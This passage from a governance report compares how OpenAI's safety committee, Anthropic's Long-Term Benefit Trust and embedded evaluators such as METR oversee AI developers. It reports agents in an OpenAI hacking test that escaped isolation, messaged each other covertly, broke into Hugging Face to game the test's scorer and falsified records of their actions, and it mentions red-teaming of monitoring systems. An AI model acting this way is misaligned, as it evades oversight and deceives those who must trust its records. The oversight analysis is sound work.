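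His remarks do not look like an adversarial use of his seat. He criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike Toner, whose 2023 paper compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. He had also published his main concerns when he joined, so his colleagues had reason to expect them. He mentioned that unsophisticated intruders had recently got into both companies' systems, which would be sensitive if he had learned it on the board. But Patel cited researchers who had used Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code, so at least part of this was already public.

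The public cannot see whether he has asked the committee for the pause he recommends. His colleagues might have considered it and refused, or he might have decided that a new member should not begin with such a large demand. His public statements show that he is willing to criticise the industry, but they are not evidence that he has changed a decision at OpenAI.

### The committee's record

The best evidence that the committee has used its powers comes from Kolter, who testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no resistance from the company.

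Kolter was under oath, and a formal delay is the kind of changed decision that constructive monitoring requires. But the public doesn't know which models were delayed, for how long, or why. A two-day wait for a missing test result would be much weaker evidence of such monitoring than a month spent fixing a dangerous fault.

His testimony came before the events that tested OpenAI most severely in 2026. The table shows what is publicly known about the committee's role in them.

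| Event | Reported role of the committee | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Oversaw OpenAI's review and received briefings on new controls | Whether anyone had told it about the earlier warning signs |
| Two-week pause in model development, after the attack | None | Whether it asked for the pause or approved the restart |
| Release of Astra, September | None, though it had the power to stop the release | Whether it asked for delays or extra safeguards |
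| Decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, September | None | Whether it objected or managers decided alone |

The July incident began during an OpenAI test of how well agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack. The test environment was meant to keep them off the internet, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

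OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw them leaving messages for each other. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The agents crashed an internal service on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing within days.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who responded to the crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance. If so, they could not have told the committee about it. A committee member would have needed to hear about the messages from the team that saw them, so a right to attend board meetings would have helped little.

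The committee's power over releases would not have helped much either, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

After the attack, OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it had imposed strict controls that slowed its research, and that it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee on the controls and their effects. It also promised to go through its review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group once it was complete. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the review.

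These descriptions all come from the company, and they do not show whether the committee changed anything. Сизов reported in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents. The committee also had a conflict of interest, because a thorough review might have required it to ask why its own oversight missed the problem. Outside investigators, who published separate findings in August, did not have this conflict.

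The costly pause that followed shows that OpenAI can slow down when its managers are worried enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reported that the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August but held back some smaller experiments. OpenAI officials explained these decisions to reporters, and the article does not mention the committee. Even if the committee approved the restart, managers may already have decided on it.

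Astra was a harder test. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI had promised to add safeguards for Critical models to the Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so when it classified Astra as Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a revision was under way. Without a published standard, the committee had no fixed requirements to hold managers to. But its power to halt a release regardless of thresholds suits this situation, because members can use their own judgement when the rules are out of date.

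OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that Altman confirmed a voluntary US government review of the model before the release. There is no comparable public account of a review by the committee. Christiano had no part in the decision because he joined several days after the release began.

He was on the committee later that month when OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described this as the company's own choice. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the bar for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done.

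The committee may have insisted on withdrawing the model, or managers may have decided to do so themselves. Managers might also have withdrawn it because they expected the committee to object. In that case, the committee would have prevented a release without acting, consistent with the economic argument for deterrence, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, where most of the year's incidents occurred.

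### Critics and defenders

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, defended the 2025 agreements as a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, expected the committee to play a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Aprill also thought the agreements protected the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit with little to do except make grants.

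The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is the best answer to him so far, but it is only a partial one, because managers who accept every request without resistance may respect the committee, or may never have received a request that required them to give up much.

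Not For Private Gain raised a more practical objection. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff. Five or six people who meet occasionally could not check the work of hundreds of researchers without help. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. His testimony does not suggest that he saw a need for such staff.

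The foundation could fix this without new powers. The memorandum requires the company to supply the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement. But most of that board's members also sit on the company's board, so they would have to demand resources from a business they help to run. Staff borrowed from the company might also hesitate to criticise managers they will later work for again, so the committee would do better to hire some of its own staff.

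OpenAI is reportedly planning a stock market listing for 2027 or sooner, which could add to the pressure. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive the listing. New shareholders could not vote those rights away while the foundation kept its special shares, but a falling share price would make each delay more visible and more expensive.

Aprill's main difficulty was that companies like OpenAI have to publish so little about their governance. The agreements do require an annual public report on the company's progress towards its mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose in it when and how the committee has used its powers. Once a delayed model is on sale, naming it and giving the reason for the delay would give competitors little useful information. It would also let outsiders judge the company by what they can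 verify, the standard Christiano proposed when he joined.

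## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main outside overseers are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees do not sit on the company's board, but they choose most of its directors. At OpenAI, by contrast, the members of the safety committee are directors and can halt a model's release themselves.

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023. It explained that becoming a public benefit corporation had not seemed enough, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue such a company's directors, which still gives directors good reason to put stockholders first. Anthropic wanted most of its directors to answer to people with no money at stake. It called the trust an experiment and did not yet recommend that other companies copy it.

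### How the trust gained a majority of the board

The trust's power comes from Class T shares, a special class that only the trust holds. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped draft the design, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. At first, the shares let the trustees elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones.

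Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the company's board within four years. It said it was going slowly because it thought young companies often work best with few people to consult, and because it wanted time to correct mistakes in the trust's design before the trust gained full power.

On 14 April 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. His appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Kingston, a business ethics professor.

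Directors appointed by the trust became a majority of the board about 17 months before the promised deadline, though critics have complained that the appointments came late. The deadline was generous for such a fast-moving industry. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion a month after Narasimhan's appointment created the majority, so the trust's directors could not outvote the others during almost all of the company's growth.

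### Who holds the votes since the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. The company set out its new structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. The structure has five classes of shares:

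| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, which belongs to seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the other three directors | None |
| A | Public shareholders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
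| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes are the first Anthropic's leaders have had. The single Class F share carries about 1,004 votes for every 1,000 that other shareholders hold on a general matter, however many new shares Anthropic sells.

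Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, does not control it alone. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four founders can control it together. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that some decisions need more than a simple majority, and that if the founders cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

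The founders can therefore choose the three directors whom the trust does not. Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board, hold two of these seats. A draft prospectus did not name anyone for the third, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. In 2023 Anthropic gave its investors a seat of their own, which Yasmin Razavi held in October 2026. After the listing, investors no longer have a seat that only they can fill.

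The trustees would need a board vote to replace Amodei as chief executive. With all seven directors present and the three founder-elected directors opposed, all four of the trust's directors would have to agree. The trustees could remove a director who refused and appoint another, but everyone at the company would then see what they were planning. Even if they succeeded, Amodei could stay on the board, because the founders elect that seat.

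The trust's power to elect most of Anthropic's directors also makes Anthropic a "controlled" company under Nasdaq rules. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from some requirements, including the one for an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee, KSL reports.

Her committee seat does not let her choose the trust's directors, but a nominating committee usually finds and interviews candidates, and part-time trustees might rely on its suggestions. Economists expect successful chief executives to gain influence over who monitors them, and having an executive on this committee who is also the chief executive's sister makes that easier. Anthropic could give up the exemption without weakening the trust.

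The new structure protects directors from impatient shareholders, but not from financial pressure. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A director who wants to delay a major model has to consider how the company will pay for these commitments.

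### How trustees are chosen and kept independent

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Each trustee serves one year at a time.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The founders' influence should fade as trustees choose their successors, but the duty to consult means it never quite disappears. A trustee who knows that the chief executive strongly dislikes a candidate may well look for someone else.

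The one-year terms have a similar drawback. They let the trustees drop a colleague who neglects the job, but also one who keeps clashing with management. A safety overseer with a longer term would find it easier to be the first to object.

The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, so a trustee who recommends an expensive delay loses no money. Companies, by contrast, often pay directors in shares. Each founder's shareholding was worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, based on the share counts in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, although the founders have pledged 80% of their personal stakes to charity.

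However, a trustee can still hope for a job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). No evidence suggests that he went easy on Anthropic as a trustee. But other trustees now know that the position can lead to an executive job, which gives ambitious ones a reason to stay on good terms with management. Requiring trustees to wait a few years before working for Anthropic would remove most of this temptation.

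### The people on the trust and the board

Only one of the first five trustees, Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving in October 2026. Two of the five seats were empty just before Stubbs filled one that month, although Anthropic was about to file for the largest share sale in history.

| Person | Position at Anthropic | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Chair of the trust | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
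| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
| Ben Bernanke | Trustee since July 2026 | Former chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee since October 2026 | Harvard astrophysicist |
| Reed Hastings | Lead independent director | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | Director, on the safety and risk committee | Former White House official under Donald Trump |
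| Vas Narasimhan | Director, on the safety and risk committee | Chief executive of Novartis |

The trust appears to have chosen all three directors in the table. Anthropic has confirmed this for Narasimhan, and the draft prospectus reserved the shareholders' three seats for the Amodeis and a person not yet named.

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four made a career in AI safety. Stubbs comes closest to a technical expert. He uses AI tools daily in his research, has written about whether other scientists can reproduce AI-assisted results, and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. But judging whether a model is hiding dangerous abilities takes different knowledge. Paul Christiano had that knowledge, but he left the trust in 2024 and nobody with a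 comparable background has replaced him.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This seems fair, and it matters more because the trustees have not used their power to put a safety specialist on the board. Narasimhan's experience is useful, because a drug company must convince regulators that a product is safe before selling it. Liddell knows how government works. But they are the only two members of the committee that oversees safety, and neither would be likely to notice by himself that engineers had designed a safety test badly. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, has a machine learning professor and a leading alignment researcher.

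The trustees also have limited time, since Shah, Fontaine and Narasimhan each run an organisation and Stubbs is a professor. A few meetings a year may be enough to choose four directors and review their work, but examining Anthropic's evidence on each new model would take more time, so the trustees would need technical staff of their own.

### What the trustees can find out

The trustees could use their agreement with Anthropic to get funding for such staff. Morley and colleagues describe the agreement as giving the trustees a broad power to request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit. Neither reason would normally justify withholding safety test results.

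Like a director's right to inspect records, this power helps only trustees who know what to ask for. They do receive some information without asking, because Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Neither Anthropic's 2023 announcement nor its lawyers' account specifies whether releasing a dangerous model is such an action.

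The trustees can also talk to the directors they elected, and Delaware law seems to let those directors share confidential information with the trust. The two members of the safety and risk committee may therefore be the trustees' best source on safety. But if managers have kept a failed test from the committee, the trustees will probably not hear of it either.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for testing models and adding safeguards as they become more dangerous, may give the trust further rights. *The Filing*, an anonymous blog post from thesythesis.ai, claims that the trust can request an external review of the company's risk reports. The post is weak evidence, but such a right would suit these trustees because outside experts could supply the knowledge they lack. The reviewers would still depend on Anthropic for evidence, and the right to request a review would not by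 itself let the trust stop a release.

Frazier found no rule in the prospectus that leaves the decision on a dangerous model to the board. If the chief executive can release a model without the board's approval, the trust's directors might not get a vote until after its release. OpenAI's arrangement is clearer on this point. Anthropic could match it by publishing a list of releases that need the board's approval.

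### Who can change or overrule the trust

Anthropic thought it rare to get such an arrangement right at the first attempt, so it left room to change the trust, even against the trustees' wishes. In the original design, there were three ways to change the trust:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the board could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of directors.
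- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the trust's power grew.

The supermajority provision drew the most criticism, partly because neither Anthropic's announcement nor its lawyers' account gave the required size of the supermajority. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI to check its entries, lists 75% of certain votes as one of two alternative thresholds that applied before November 2025 (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2026). Fortune (2026) described an academic paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

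Anthropic addressed some of this criticism in its prospectus. Because Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion, critics had feared that a few large investors could together remove the trust. The new voting rules make that much harder, because strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares and the founders outvote everyone else on general matters.

The main threat to the trust now comes from inside the company. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Stokel-Walker found that changing the structure would be very difficult because it needs substantial agreement from several parties. They can both be right, since seven founders and thousands of employees do not easily agree. The founders and employees are most likely to agree when the trust has just tried to dismiss a popular chief executive.

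If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees and founders could defeat the trustees in a vote, so the employees would not need to threaten to quit, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. Many of them also own shares and would lose a lot of money if a trustee stopped a profitable model. But the employees' vote also protects the trust from founders who act alone, and staff who joined Anthropic for its mission might defend the trust. The trustees would still be wise to get to know the staff before a crisis, which OpenAI's independent directors failed to do.

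The trust's power should grow as the founders leave. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The trust would still elect four directors, and the Class A shareholders would then elect the other three. The board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so nobody could replace all the directors in one year's election.

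Outsiders have little power to make the trustees do their job. The trust exists to serve a purpose and has no beneficiaries who could sue, so its founding agreement lets Anthropic enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention nobody who can enforce it for the public. So most of those who can sue passive trustees profit when the trustees do nothing. OpenAI's nonprofit, by comparison, answers to two attorneys general.

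### Whether the trust has ever opposed management

The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director, blocked a decision or otherwise opposed Anthropic's management. Its best opportunity to do so came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

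Anthropic created the trust to consider long-range questions like this one. In 2023 the company gave the example of making sure that its leaders carefully evaluated models for catastrophic risks and did not put being first to market above everything else. But the public does not know whether the trustees supported the change, argued against it or had much say in it.

The new policy took effect seven weeks before Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust's directors a majority, so they could not have outvoted the rest of the board. They could have objected publicly or resigned, but there is no record that any of them did. The trustees may have agreed with the change. A person who cares about safety could reasonably think that a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful competitor takes the lead. But outsiders cannot tell whether the trust agreed with management for good reasons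 or never questioned it.

Anthropic has sometimes put caution ahead of sales. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and it has chosen not to develop image and video generators so it can use its computing power for research and safety. Anthropic presents these as its own decisions in the prospectus, and nothing suggests that the trustees asked for them.

Less is publicly known about the trust's actions than about those of OpenAI's committee, whose chair testified that it had formally requested two delays. This is partly because no lawsuit has exposed Anthropic's private messages. The listing will reveal a little more, because a public company must announce within days that a director has left, and this would include a director removed by the trustees. The trustees' private advice, which is probably most of what they do, will stay hidden unless Anthropic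 publishes it.

### What distance from the board changes

Trustees who do not attend board meetings learn fewer secrets that they could leak. They can judge whether directors take safety seriously without learning how Anthropic trains its models. None of the four current trustees is known to work for a competitor. Trustees do not owe Anthropic a director's duty of loyalty, so their obligation to keep its secrets presumably depends on agreements with the company.

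The trustees' distance from the company does not remove the risk of sensitive information reaching competitors, because trustees can request such information and may move to another company. Christiano, for example, later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, though by then any technical details he remembered from Anthropic would have been largely out of date. A trustee who moved to a competitor within weeks would be a greater concern, and a waiting period would also help in that case.

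The same distance makes the trustees slow to act. To stop a dangerous release, they would have to hear about the problem, get the evidence, persuade their four directors and possibly replace one, all before the model went on sale. The trust is better suited to dealing with a board that has ignored warnings for a year. Anthropic seems to have intended this, as it said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

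The Trust's slowness may make Amodei more open with its trustees. They advise Anthropic's leaders but cannot take over any decision, so he has less reason to withhold information from them than from a strict board of the kind that Adams and Ferreira modelled. He might be more willing to discuss a worrying test result with a trustee than with a director who could quickly force a vote. He would have more reason to be cautious if he expected the trustees to pass the result on to the directors they chose.

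The trustees therefore depend mostly on what managers and directors choose to tell them, and may learn of a problem too late. The trustees would monitor the company better if they also heard regularly from people who see the safety tests firsthand, such as Anthropic's safety researchers or the embedded evaluators the company has promised to admit.

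## Evaluators, auditors and other overseers without a board seat

Anthropic's trustees and the members of OpenAI's safety committee learn about most safety tests from other people. Some overseers have no board seat but work much closer to the tests or have legal authority. Useful points of comparison with directors are what each can see and stop, who pays and can remove them, what they may publish, and what keeps one company's secrets from reaching another.

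### Three outsiders at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In late July 2026, about two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims. Ryan Greenblatt was chief scientist of Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety.

OpenAI planned a two-day visit. It first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. The transcripts recorded what individual agents did and how they reasoned. After the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. Over six days, they also analysed the messages the agents had sent each other and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

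A director could probably have demanded the same records. But few directors would have noticed that the first set was incomplete, and most would have struggled to understand transcripts that were often many books long.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate even though OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to care more about learning how the test's automatic scorer worked than about stealing the answers. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts. Other overseers, such as a board that receives test records automatically, therefore can't assume that the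 records are accurate.

The investigation was limited to seven questions agreed between OpenAI and the researchers, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's own investigation was adequate. The period studied began on 26 June, about a month after an OpenAI team first saw agents leaving each other messages. The report therefore does not establish who at OpenAI knew about the early warning signs, or whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee.

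The researchers could not run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had locked away, and they had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. They had so much to read that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) treated this as a reason to doubt the study's completeness. The criticism is fair, but the researchers had raised the problem themselves. They also estimated how much they were missing by taking 100 random messages and trying to find the agent that wrote each one.

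OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version contained more than 100. The researchers state at the start of the report that OpenAI cut nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text mentions it.

The RBC-Ukraine article *Контроль замість безпеки* claimed that OpenAI had changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis. But according to the report itself, OpenAI commented on them and the researchers made the edits.

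METR took no payment, but it depended on OpenAI for access, including about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues wrote that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions. Still, evaluators depend on companies to invite them back, while directors keep their right to see records until they are removed.

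The report came out six weeks after the attack. Two other exercises on METR's list of its work are closer to constructive monitoring, because outsiders found faults that a company could fix before an agent exploited them. In one, a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Researchers from METR and Redwood later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

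### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An evaluator on a short visit learns little about how a company behaves the rest of the year. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with continuing access but no board seat. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

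Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in private than in public, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Two unnamed people told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, because they feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

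Ten days later, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of an AI company's systems and the company's own.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. The METR staff cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction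 was justified.

Under these terms, METR can learn things it would not have known to ask about. Someone who works alongside the testing team may hear about a failed test before anyone writes a report on it, while a director or trustee would have to wait for the report. An executive would also find it harder to hide evidence from six people in the building than from a board that meets a few times a year.

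METR cannot stop a release. If it finds a dangerous fault, it can warn Anthropic or publish, but publication may come too late. Anthropic's trustees and the two directors on its safety and risk committee have formal power but lack METR's technical knowledge. Anthropic could let METR report urgent findings directly to those trustees and directors, without going through the chief executive.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators. In the first, evaluators carry out narrow studies and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Only METR has reached the third. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological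 weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

A trial period is sensible when the two sides have not worked together before, but it gives a new evaluator a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic, which decides who moves up to the next tier. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing the requirements for moving up.

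Evaluators also differ in who pays them. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need Anthropic's money.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

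Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may meet that condition, but its managers could still worry about losing a valuable partner. Financial auditors can face similar pressure. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, its auditor Arthur Andersen earned more from selling Enron other services than from auditing its accounts.

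### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access" to internal models and systems, including source code, training data and discussions with staff. The table shows what each assessor will examine.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff the assessors may speak to |
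| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | The first phase covers one training run |
| Transluce | The quality of tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's development | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

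In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. The agreements are for short pilots. Apollo will send six people for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack, where an evaluator might have found the team that saw agents leaving each other messages in May. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

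Apollo's terms are better on publication than on access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned only from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has its own evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours like those in Ilya Sutskever's memo, but an employee's warning may reach the public without any details.

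METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. These may be harder to arrange at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers that month for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. All three had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation.

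The public evidence does not establish why they lost their jobs. But Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to evaluators. If that is right, the dismissals have made evaluators' work harder, whatever the reason for them. California's SB 53, which protects some whistleblowers, may not cover a conversation with a private evaluator. OpenAI could tell its staff in writing what they may share, as Anthropic has done for METR.

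### Keeping competitors' secrets apart

US competition law would generally stop one person from being a director of both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it doesn't bar an evaluator from working with both. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR assess the risks from AI agents they used internally. The report states that the companies made no redactions that mattered to its conclusions, apart from those it notes.

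METR's main safeguard is to limit who knows what. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only certain staff may see. The policy mainly guards against careless conversation and insecure computer systems. It would do less to stop a dishonest employee, although it limits what that employee could leak.

METR could also lose secrets to hackers. In August 2026 it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using publicly available models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believed they had not reached sensitive information. Every evaluator that holds companies' secrets gives hackers another target, so it seems wise to keep the most valuable material on the company's own computers, as Anthropic's arrangement allows.

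In the October negotiations, the companies considered stricter measures, including having their employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Constant observation would discourage staff from raising concerns. The restriction on working at two companies would do less harm if it applied to individuals rather than whole organisations, because METR could then send different people to each company and still compare their general findings.

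An evaluator has less to gain from leaking than a director aligned with a rival does. METR sells no AI models and owns no stake in a company that does, though its staff could later join a competitor of the company they evaluated. The field is also small. METR began as part of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and separated from it in 2023, and Christiano now sits on the OpenAI committee that oversees the models METR is assessing. OpenAI and METR should disclose this connection when they publish their findings, though it does not suggest that Christiano and METR would be lenient with each other.

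### Auditors who report to directors

An auditor checks an organisation against a standard, such as accounting rules or the company's own safety policy. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposed that AI companies set up permanent internal audit teams. The auditors would be employees, but they would report to the board instead of to senior managers.

Schuett places internal audit in a system with three "lines". The people who build and sell a product form the first line and are responsible for its risks. Specialist risk staff form the second line, which advises and challenges the first. Internal auditors form the third line and check whether the other two are doing their jobs. Employees can also report concerns to them.

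Such a team might have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. An internal auditor could have questioned both the staff who saw the agents' messages and the leaders who later dealt with the crash, then told the safety committee what each group knew.

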